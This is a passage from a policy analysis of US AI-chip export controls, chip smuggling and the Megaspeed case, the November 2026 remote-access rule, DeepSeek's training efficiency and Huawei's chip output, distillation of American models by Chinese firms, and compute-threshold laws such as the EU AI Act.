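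*US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reported that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had gone to data centres used by Chinese AI companies while the Diffusion Rule was neither enforced nor replaced. The May guidance closed only part of the gap, because it covered only chips bought for Chinese-owned companies. A Malaysian-owned data centre could still buy chips and rent them to any paying customer.

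### Smuggling

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken into China. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to work from press reports, online advertisements and conversations with traders. The central estimate is about seven times the number of H200s that ByteDance and Tencent are reported to have received legally in the summer of 2026.

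Prosecutors have caught a small part of this trade. The Trump administration has charged seventeen people in six investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments (2026). In a Florida case from November 2025, prosecutors accused four people of sending 400 A100s to China via Malaysia and Thailand. The defendants had allegedly bought them through a Tampa company that called itself a property business but had never sold any property.

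A Texas case involved H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million. Buyers told suppliers that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries such as Thailand. Workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, Sandkyan, before the chips were exported as ordinary computer parts. The Justice Department announced the case on 8 December 2025, the day President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. At $30,000 a chip, $160 million buys about 5,300 chips, so the think tank's central estimate could be right only if there were many more such schemes.

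BIS checks sales mostly through paperwork, and smugglers rely on this. Once a server has reached a warehouse in a country to which it can be exported without a licence, the American seller has usually been paid and has little reason to ask where it goes next.

### Megaspeed

Renting and smuggling can be hard to tell apart from outside, and the best-known investigation concerns a company that US officials suspect of doing both. Megaspeed International, based in Singapore, began as a spin-off of the Chinese gaming company 7Road. It buys Nvidia chips and rents out computing power at its data centres. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites press reports that put its deals with Nvidia at $12 billion. The business was probably lawful at the time if Chinese customers used all those chips over a network, but somebody broke the law if any of the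 chips went to China.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. That month BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side of the case.

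*The New York Times* reported that Commerce had halted its own inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators and said a senior Commerce official had agreed to it. Commerce officials replied that no senior official had interfered or told the investigators to share information with Nvidia. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese report, includes both accounts.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it follows American export rules, that Alice Huang left in August 2025, and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate the allegations. Prosecutors had announced no charges against the company by late November 2026.

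The case became a scandal that month, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with Alice Huang. The policy concern was a conflict of interest, because export controls depend on Nvidia to screen its customers and Megaspeed was a large one. Nvidia reinstated him as president, chief executive and director on 23 November. The board said information from senior US officials had made it confident that his return posed no national security risk. It kept its independent investigation open, set up a committee of outside directors to oversee export compliance and began looking for a chief compliance officer.

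Later the same day, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will refuse licences for these seven by default. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim to have proved any. Reuters identified one of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as a subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would fight the listing.

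Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who favours tighter controls, doubted the listing would work. BIS had left out a footnote it often uses to extend such listings to chips made abroad with American technology, and nearly all Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan. BIS replied that its rules already covered all advanced AI chips wherever they were made, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). BIS is probably right about its powers, given how broadly it wrote the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. But Nvidia had already refused to sell to Megaspeed for seventeen months, so the listing mainly affects other suppliers.

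The delay in listing Megaspeed is harder to defend. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted the company on the list but Commerce, which was in charge, had not acted. Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying Lutnick was being careful not to upset China.

### The November rule

On 16 November, days after Huang's resignation, BIS released a 132-page interim final rule on remote access to AI chips. Interim final rules take effect before the agency takes comments. This one took effect on 19 November, with comments open until 19 January 2027. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did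 not write.

The rule restricts the supply of the chip itself rather than treating its rental as an export. A supplier now needs a licence to export an advanced AI chip, or to pass one on abroad, if it knows the chip will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance, the US measure of a chip's arithmetic speed) to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the fullest account of how this works.

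Under US export law, a supplier "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that the thing is true, and it can't avoid this standard by choosing not to ask. The control also continues after the first sale. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents them to Chinese ones, the change of use can require a licence, even if the chips have changed hands in between.

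The limit applies to all the Chinese customers of a data centre together, so twenty Chinese tenants with 50 H100s each would put a centre over it. Sites also count together if they are "linked", meaning networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Otherwise an operator could avoid the limit by splitting one large data centre into ten small ones on paper.

Data centres that were already over the limit when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a company that intends to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, although the wording looks weak because it doesn't affect the chips an operator already has.

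The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to any user in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where officials see a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips will be diverted. BIS decides on applications case by case. Exporters do not need this licence to supply companies with American headquarters or an American parent, provided that the supplier reports the shipments, which Stan says it must do monthly. According to Morrison Foerster, this exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so an American cloud company that rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers at a site in Malaysia would still come under the data-centre control.

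BIS exempted recommendation systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each customer sees. Commerce said that these don't pose the same threat to national security. The distinction is sensible in principle but hard to check, because the same chips can rank videos and train a language model on the same day, and an inspector can't tell which they are doing by looking at the servers.

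If an advanced chip's designer is not on an approved list, the companies that make and package the chip now have fewer ways to show that it is not meant for a data centre. The change is meant to address the problem that let TSMC make silicon that ended up in a Huawei processor.

BIS finally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule as well. BIS had never enforced the rule's export control on the weights of advanced closed models, and the repeal removed it. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, so the United States still claims authority over Nvidia chips shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia.

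### What 12 million TPP allows

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold is equivalent to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

That is about 95 servers. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so a data centre reaches the limit with around 333 of them, which provide the same total computing power.

The rule limits speed, and a patient customer can still do a lot of arithmetic slowly. At full speed an H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If 758 of them sustain 40 per cent of that for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, they do:

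758 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

At that rate, training Kimi K2.5, the Chinese model from January 2026, would take about seven and a half months, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power it used. Training Llama 3.1 405B would take four years, and Grok 4 about 53 years. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve these times.

So a Chinese developer can still rent enough computing power at one data centre, without a licence, to train a useful model or run many experiments, but not to train a model near the size of the largest American ones. It can also run a finished model at that scale, though only for a modest number of customers. If one copy needs 30 chips, 758 chips can run 25 copies.

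The limit applies to each data centre or linked group, so a developer could legally rent 700 H100s at each of ten unrelated sites. It would struggle to combine the sites for a single training run, because connecting them closely enough would probably make them "linked". But it could run a separate experiment at each site, or use each to run copies of a model for different customers, without connecting them. Developers spend more of their compute on experiments and inference than on final training runs, so this gap may matter more than it first appears.

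The threshold is also far below what Washington has allowed into China itself. By May 2026 BIS had approved Alibaba for 75,000 H200s, which have the same TPP as H100s. That is about a hundred times the number that all Chinese customers together, including Alibaba, may rent at a Malaysian data centre before the data centre's suppliers need a licence. Alibaba's H200s also required a licence, with conditions on how it uses them. The main thing the rule could stop is Chinese companies renting newer chips abroad than any they could buy, which they had already been doing. In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Tencent was using thousands of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, through a Japanese company called Datasection.

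### Enforcement, cost and the choice of countries

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) lists enforcement capacity, compliance costs and the choice of countries as the open questions. Enforcement is the most serious. For years BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Checking rented computing is harder than checking that a shipment has arrived, because inspectors must find out who the customers are and who owns them. US officials have spent more than a year looking into the ownership of Megaspeed alone. A Chinese developer could rent through a new company with a Singaporean director and an address in Dubai.

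BIS has moved much of the checking to the industry. Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including checks for indirect Chinese ownership. An operator that fails to do this properly could lose access to Nvidia's chips, which a cloud company can hardly survive without. The Commerce and Justice departments say that fines in export cases have risen eighteenfold since the Biden administration. These penalties should deter large companies with a reputation and future orders to protect, but they will do less to deter a company set up for one deal, whose owner is willing to abandon it. The Megaspeed case suggests that more inspectors would not have been enough, because Commerce already had suspicions and the support of other agencies and still waited.

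A Malaysian cloud company now has to wait for a licence before it can expand, while an American competitor in Malaysia does not. Companies across Southeast Asia may see this as a way to protect Amazon and Microsoft, presented as security policy, and some may buy Huawei's chips instead. Defenders of the rule can point out that American companies are easier for Washington to inspect and punish, and that Huawei can't yet make enough good chips to replace Nvidia's. Morrison Foerster say that BIS made "significant but contestable" assertions in the rule about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies had been legal. A company that relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice could now face questions about business it had good reason to think was allowed.

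The smuggling cases explain why Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand are among the five countries. The reason for including Brazil is less clear, although TikTok is building a large data centre there. Because smugglers can move to a sixth country, BIS has threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or additions to the Entity List. The data-centre control applies worldwide, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting in Japan instead of Thailand. Singapore's government has not defended the old arrangement. Lawrence Wong, the prime minister, said the day after the Megaspeed listing that he did not want companies to use his country as "a conduit" around American controls.

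Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, expected the rule to affect China far more than blacklisting any one company would. That seems right if BIS enforces it, because a listed company can reopen under another name, while the new control applies to the chips themselves. The licences that BIS grants or refuses before 17 February will be the first real evidence.

### Bills in Congress

Congress began working on the rental gap before BIS did. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control remote access to restricted technology. BIS's new rule does much of this under existing law, but it depends on somebody exporting a chip or transferring it abroad. A Chinese developer that rents chips in Virginia therefore appears to escape the rule, because those chips have never left the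 United States. The Act would cover that case and make the rule harder to challenge in court. It went to the Senate after the House vote, but it is not among the three export bills congressional leaders have chosen to attach to the annual defence bill.

One of those three, the Chip Security Act, targets smuggling. As introduced in 2025, it would allow advanced AI chips to be exported only if they had a way of verifying their location, and would require exporters to tell BIS if a chip turned up in the wrong place.

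The usual proposal for location verification relies on the speed of light. A trusted server, say in Singapore, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer comes back in 4 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 800 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 400 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. An owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer.

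This method needs no satellite receiver and reveals nothing about the work the chip is doing. A smuggler could defeat it by disconnecting the chip or, with difficulty, by extracting the key and putting it in another device near the server. A disconnected chip would show up as missing, and BIS could then ask the buyer to produce it, which would be much better than discovering a diversion two years later. Location verification does not address renting, however, because a rented chip in Malaysia is where its owner said it would be.

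Nvidia has argued strongly against building back doors or remote off-switches into chips, saying that hackers could use them and foreign customers would stop trusting American products. The worry about foreign customers is real, since Chinese regulators questioned the company about the H20 in 2025, soon after American legislators proposed tracking. But a location check doesn't require an off-switch, and in December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed location software that customers could choose to install. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether to make location checks compulsory and who would see the results.

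The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The immediate effect on trade would be small, because BIS already applies a presumption of denial to export licenses for Nvidia's B200. The bill would mainly prevent the administration from reversing that policy, as it did for the H20 and the H200. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China as tightly as the United States does.

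In July, when legislators first moved to put the three measures into the defence bill, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Nvidia scandal then brought more support from both parties, and OpenAI and other leading developers backed the bills. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last legislator whose agreement was needed, approved attaching them to the defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress had passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the three measures had a good chance of becoming law, but neither chamber had yet voted on the final package.

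## DeepSeek and the dispute over whether chip controls work

All of these rules and bills rest on the assumption that a Chinese developer with fewer good chips will build weaker models, or at least run fewer copies of them. People who dispute that assumption usually cite DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng founded in Hangzhou in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 a month later. Both came close to the best American models of the time, although DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American rules.

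### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek published unusually detailed training figures in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Its engineers used 2,048 H800s, the H100 variant with slower links. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on the full cluster. Training the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000 chip-hours, and the final tuning took 5,000. The total of 2.788 million chip-hours comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

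That sum covers only the final training run, though newspapers often repeated it as the price of building a frontier model. DeepSeek's engineers said they had left out earlier research and the test runs they used to settle the design. The sum also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips, which would cost about $61 million at $30,000 each. It can fairly be compared with the cost of other final training runs. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, at almost the same hourly price, is $490 million, about 88 times as much. Grok 4 came out seven months later and was a much stronger model, so only part of the difference is due to efficiency.

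V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the usual formula gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

V3's training run averaged about 343 trillion operations a second per chip over 2.664 million chip-hours. An H800 can do 989 trillion a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for most of the work. The chips therefore ran at between 17 and 35 per cent of full speed, which is ordinary for a large run. The reported hours are enough to explain V3 without the secret stock of better chips that some American executives suspected DeepSeek of using, but they don't show how many chips it used for experiments.

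The survey *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's V3 outperformed Llama 3.1 with less than a tenth of the compute Meta used for the largest Llama.

### How V3 saved computing power

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most of the weights are in blocks called experts. At each layer, a small calculation chooses eight experts for the token, and almost all the others are not used. Training would have taken about eighteen times as much compute if all 671 billion weights had been used for every token, as they are in an ordinary language model.

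Some experts are selected too often, and the chips that hold them fall behind while other chips sit idle. After each training step, DeepSeek's software lowered the selection scores of overloaded experts and raised those of underused ones. Google had used the basic expert design in 2020, and the French company Mistral had used it in January 2024. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) concludes that V3's architecture was not a sudden breakthrough.

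DeepSeek also sped up training by doing most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than 16-bit ones. One very large value can make a whole batch inaccurate, because the computer stretches the scale to fit it and then rounds the small values crudely. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, so that a large value affected only its own group, and regularly moved running totals into a more precise format. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss from 16-bit training.

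Spreading the experts over many servers creates a lot of traffic between chips. Without changes to handle it, V3's chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating. DeepSeek's engineers ran two streams of work through the cluster at once, so that one could calculate while the other's data was in transit. They also sent each token to no more than four servers and set aside 20 of the processing units on each chip to move data. The export rules influenced this part of V3's design more than any other, because the H800 differed from the H100 in its slower links between chips.

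V3 also uses less memory when it answers users. A language model keeps a record of the earlier tokens in a conversation so that it doesn't have to process them again, and in long conversations this record can fill a chip's memory. V3 compresses the record, which lets each chip serve more people.

### R1 and the alarm of January 2025

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model wrote out long chains of reasoning, and the training reinforced those that ended in a correct answer. *LLMs4All* reports that R1 matched the reasoning of OpenAI's o1. R1 came out about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1, and DeepSeek let anyone download its weights. DeepSeek later said the extra training cost $294,000.

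On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost $589 billion of its market value, a figure repeated in *DeepSeek's leaked investor call* (Beliūnas, 2026). Investors had reasoned that Nvidia would sell fewer chips if good models needed so few. Instead, its quarterly revenue rose from about $39 billion at the time to $115.8 billion by October 2026, because developers spent what they saved on bigger models and more users.

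Officials worried for a different reason. The US government had aimed to keep as large a lead as possible, but on the newest kind of model the lead was down to a few months. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

### Did the controls help DeepSeek or hold it back?

Critics of the controls argue that scarcity makes engineers inventive, and that DeepSeek learned to do more with worse chips because it couldn't buy the best ones. This is convincing for DeepSeek's work on slow links between chips but less so for the rest of its work. American developers also want to economise, because compute is their largest expense, and Google, which had more chips than almost anyone, used mixture-of-experts models years before DeepSeek did.

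Critics also argue that such methods can make up for poorer hardware. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, took this view in June 2025, saying that open-source design and chip packaging would let China shrug off the controls (Lim, 2025, *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls*). Critics also agree with Nvidia that keeping its chips out of China strengthens Huawei. They conclude that the controls deprive American companies of a market and speed up a competitor's progress, while delaying China only briefly.

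Defenders of the controls reply that V3 was a poor test. DeepSeek could lawfully buy H800s until October 2023, and High-Flyer had reportedly bought about 10,000 A100s before the first rule. Since an H800 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, V3 mainly shows what a good team could do with chips that a badly drafted rule allowed. *The Information* reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips, and Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this.

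Defenders of the controls also say that efficiency gains help most where there is most compute. If a new method lets each chip do the work of three, a company with 20,000 chips now has the equivalent of 60,000, while one with a million has the equivalent of three million. The ratio between them is the same, but the absolute gap has tripled. Because DeepSeek published its methods, American companies could adopt them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but said that America still had the advantage in total compute, which determines how widely a country can use its models. But the size of the American lead offers little reassurance if a model only has to be good enough for a particular military or criminal use.

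The best evidence for defenders of the controls comes from Liang, DeepSeek's founder. In July 2024 he told a Chinese interviewer that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that he named compute again at a meeting with investors in May 2026, when explaining what kept Chinese developers from catching the Americans. A founder who is raising money has an incentive to blame something that money can buy, but Liang gave the same answer in 2024, when he had no plans to raise any.

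At the same meeting he put DeepSeek's computing power at roughly 20,000 H100s, as Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei's AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* reports. The five big American developers averaged about 1.2 million at the end of 2025, sixty times as many.

### How much Huawei can make

Huawei can replace Nvidia in China only if it makes enough chips. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that it will make 1.5 million in 2026, against about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's main chip, the Ascend 950, does about a seventh as much arithmetic as Nvidia's B300 and half as much as the H100 from 2022. Huawei will therefore produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

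Export rules explain much of this. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the lithography machines needed to make the densest chips. High-bandwidth memory is even scarcer. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei can use, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese memory factories expand. By then the lower speed of Huawei's chips will matter more.

Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has shelved plans to sell AI chips worldwide because Chinese customers want more than it can make. This supports critics of H200 sales, who say Huawei lacks factory capacity rather than customers.

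The Council on Foreign Relations has claimed that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei's output below half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which imply that a hundredfold increase would give Huawei about four times Nvidia's present output. The council's warning about exports is more plausible. It calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce before 2028 or 2029. Exporters had asked to sell Chinese companies more than three million H200s and similar chips.

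Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of the shortage at a single site. Huawei doesn't publish the number of chips there, so Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, inferred it from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on the roofs, estimated how much heat these could remove and, from that, how much power the computers could draw. They then used Huawei's sales figures to judge which chips were inside. They estimate that the three buildings now working hold 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000.

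That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The top of the range would be an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when a building now under construction should open.

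Horinger has seven per cent of the computing power of the world's largest data centre, but if all of it worked on a single model at 30 per cent of full speed, it could repeat V3's pre-training in less than two days. In ninety days it could do about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, more than a third of the estimate for Grok 4. Huawei would have to turn away its other customers to do that, and the run would leave no computing power for experiments.

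American rules are also no longer the only cause of the shortage. In early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had kept them off the mainland. Together they had more than seven times Horinger's computing power.

### DeepSeek on Huawei's chips

DeepSeek previewed its V4 models in April 2026, and Huawei announced that its Ascend systems could run them. V4-Pro, the larger model, cost $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $30 at OpenAI and $25 at Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). DeepSeek said it expected to cut the price once Huawei made more Ascend 950s. Until then, it couldn't serve the model at full speed to everyone who wanted it, according to the South China Morning Post. The controls hadn't stopped DeepSeek from building a good, cheap model, but they had left the company short of chips to run it on.

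By December, according to DeepSeek, the new Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial traffic for V4.1 Flash, a smaller and faster model. The company also released the software it used to run the model on them. In a two-hour sample reported in TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for a first token was 277 milliseconds, and the model then produced about 138 tokens a second for each user. Most of the input had already been processed and stored, so the wait was shorter than it would be for new material. Lian's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that each chip earned 118 yuan (about $17) an hour at off-peak prices.

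All of this concerns inference, where Huawei's slower arithmetic matters less than it does in training. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, tested Liang's statement that four Huawei chips equal one of Nvidia's. He found it reasonable for inference, but estimated that training would take eight to ten Huawei chips for each Nvidia GB300. DeepSeek reportedly had about 16,000 Huawei chips, plausibly enough to run its models for users and do much of the tuning after pre-training. Nothing published shows that DeepSeek used them to pre-train V4.

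Another Chinese company, Meituan, has gone further with domestic chips. Best known for food delivery, it said in June that it had trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. The model uses about 48 billion parameters for each token and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens, so the run took about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, three times V3's total. Cunningham finds the account technically consistent. Chinese hardware can therefore complete a large run, but nobody has yet used it to produce a leading model. LongCat performs about as well as Google's lightweight Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

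The critics' strongest argument is about software. In September DeepSeek adapted its main programming tools for Huawei's chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe an exchange in which DeepSeek gets hardware it can't otherwise buy and Huawei gets engineers who know what a frontier model needs. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. DeepSeek gives the software away, so every other Chinese developer can leave Nvidia more easily too. Beijing would have pushed for this anyway, but DeepSeek would have had much less reason to do the work if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

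### How far behind the models are

Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. For example, R1 took about four months to match o1, and Kimi K2.5 took six months to equal Grok 4's score on Epoch's index.

DeepSeek's seven-month lag is small given that it has perhaps a sixtieth of the computing power of a typical American rival. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so seven months of growth corresponds to a factor of about two and a half. The lag is small partly because a final training run uses only a small share of a company's chips, so a developer can concentrate what it has on one good model. Latecomers can also copy published methods and skip the failed experiments. Renting chips abroad also helped.

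The controls therefore seem to have had a large effect on how much computing power China has and a modest one on the quality of its best models. That may justify the controls for a government that mainly fears large-scale use, such as thousands of copies of a model working on weapons research or cyberattacks, but seven months is a short delay for one that wants to keep a particular capability out of China altogether.

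CNBC reported in November that China's lag could widen through 2027 because of tighter access to Nvidia's chips and efforts to stop Chinese companies copying American models. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, Tao (2026) quotes Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, who agreed that the gap "could persist for quite some time" and blamed the cost of large training clusters. Xiang thought China could still lead in making useful AI cheap.

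### Distillation

A developer short of compute can save much of it by learning from someone else's model. In distillation, engineers send a strong model many questions, record its answers and train their own model to produce similar ones. The weaker model learns from worked examples of good reasoning instead of having to find them by trial and error. Developers openly distill their own models. DeepSeek, for instance, used an early version of R1 to improve V3's reasoning. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it.

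In a February 2026 memo to a congressional committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of getting around OpenAI's access restrictions to copy the abilities of American models. On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

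The companies allegedly bought access through resellers, who spread requests over so many accounts that banning one achieved little. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces training material, and to grade other answers against a set of criteria. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data. It has not published the data, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

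The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters. DeepSeek had addressed an earlier version of the charge in 2025. It said that V3's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that this was unintentional. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Other critics pointed out that American developers had also trained on other people's writing without permission.

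Distillation appears to have been a useful supplement to DeepSeek's own training rather than a replacement for it. If exchanges average 2,000 tokens, 150,000 of them would total 300 million tokens, or 0.002 per cent of V3's pre-training data. Later training stages use far less data, so 150,000 good examples could make a noticeable difference there. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would be much more useful.

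Anthropic argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for chip controls, because outsiders mistake copied abilities for Chinese innovation and because copying at scale needs advanced chips. The first reason is fair but limited. The second is weak for simple imitation. Training a model of V3's size on all of MiniMax's exchanges, at 2,000 tokens each, would take about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The 758 H100s that Chinese customers can rent at one foreign data centre without triggering the November licence rule could do that in under six hours. The second reason is stronger when a company uses Claude to write or grade problems and then has its own model attempt them millions of times, because that takes many chips.

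Anthropic's proposed remedies mostly concern access. It has built software to spot suspicious patterns, shares its findings with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities, and vets accounts for students, researchers and start-ups more carefully. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training data without making them worse for customers. This will be difficult because a clear explanation of how to solve a problem helps a student and a rival model for much the same reason. Detection is also difficult because each prompt looks harmless and only the pattern across thousands of accounts reveals the copying.

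## Laws that apply above a set amount of training compute

Some laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which developers must test their models, protect them from theft and report accidents. Lawmakers try to set the threshold low enough to cover any model that could help someone make a weapon or attack a hospital's computers, but high enough to exempt universities and small companies.

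| | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in FLOP | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Further test for the heaviest duties | None | None | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Enforcer | Commerce Department | European Commission's AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services |
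| Largest fine | None in the order | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Position in December 2026 | Revoked January 2025 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

### The American order of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies to notify the federal government if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls this the first living example of a compute threshold. Companies also had to describe how they protected the model's weights and share the results of any red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. The order didn't require red-teaming, but Heim and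 Koessler expected companies to do it anyway, because a company with no results to report would look irresponsible.

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Specialised biology tools need about a hundred times less compute than general models, so a single threshold would not have covered any of them. Heim and Koessler weren't sure that a threshold makes sense in this field, because researchers know little about how the abilities of these tools grow with compute, and data quality matters more than it does for language models. At the prices Heim and Koessler use, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million and 10^23 cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford.

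President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department finished a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly. Legislators in California and New York later adopted the order's general threshold of 10^26.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Every provider of such a model in the EU must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft.

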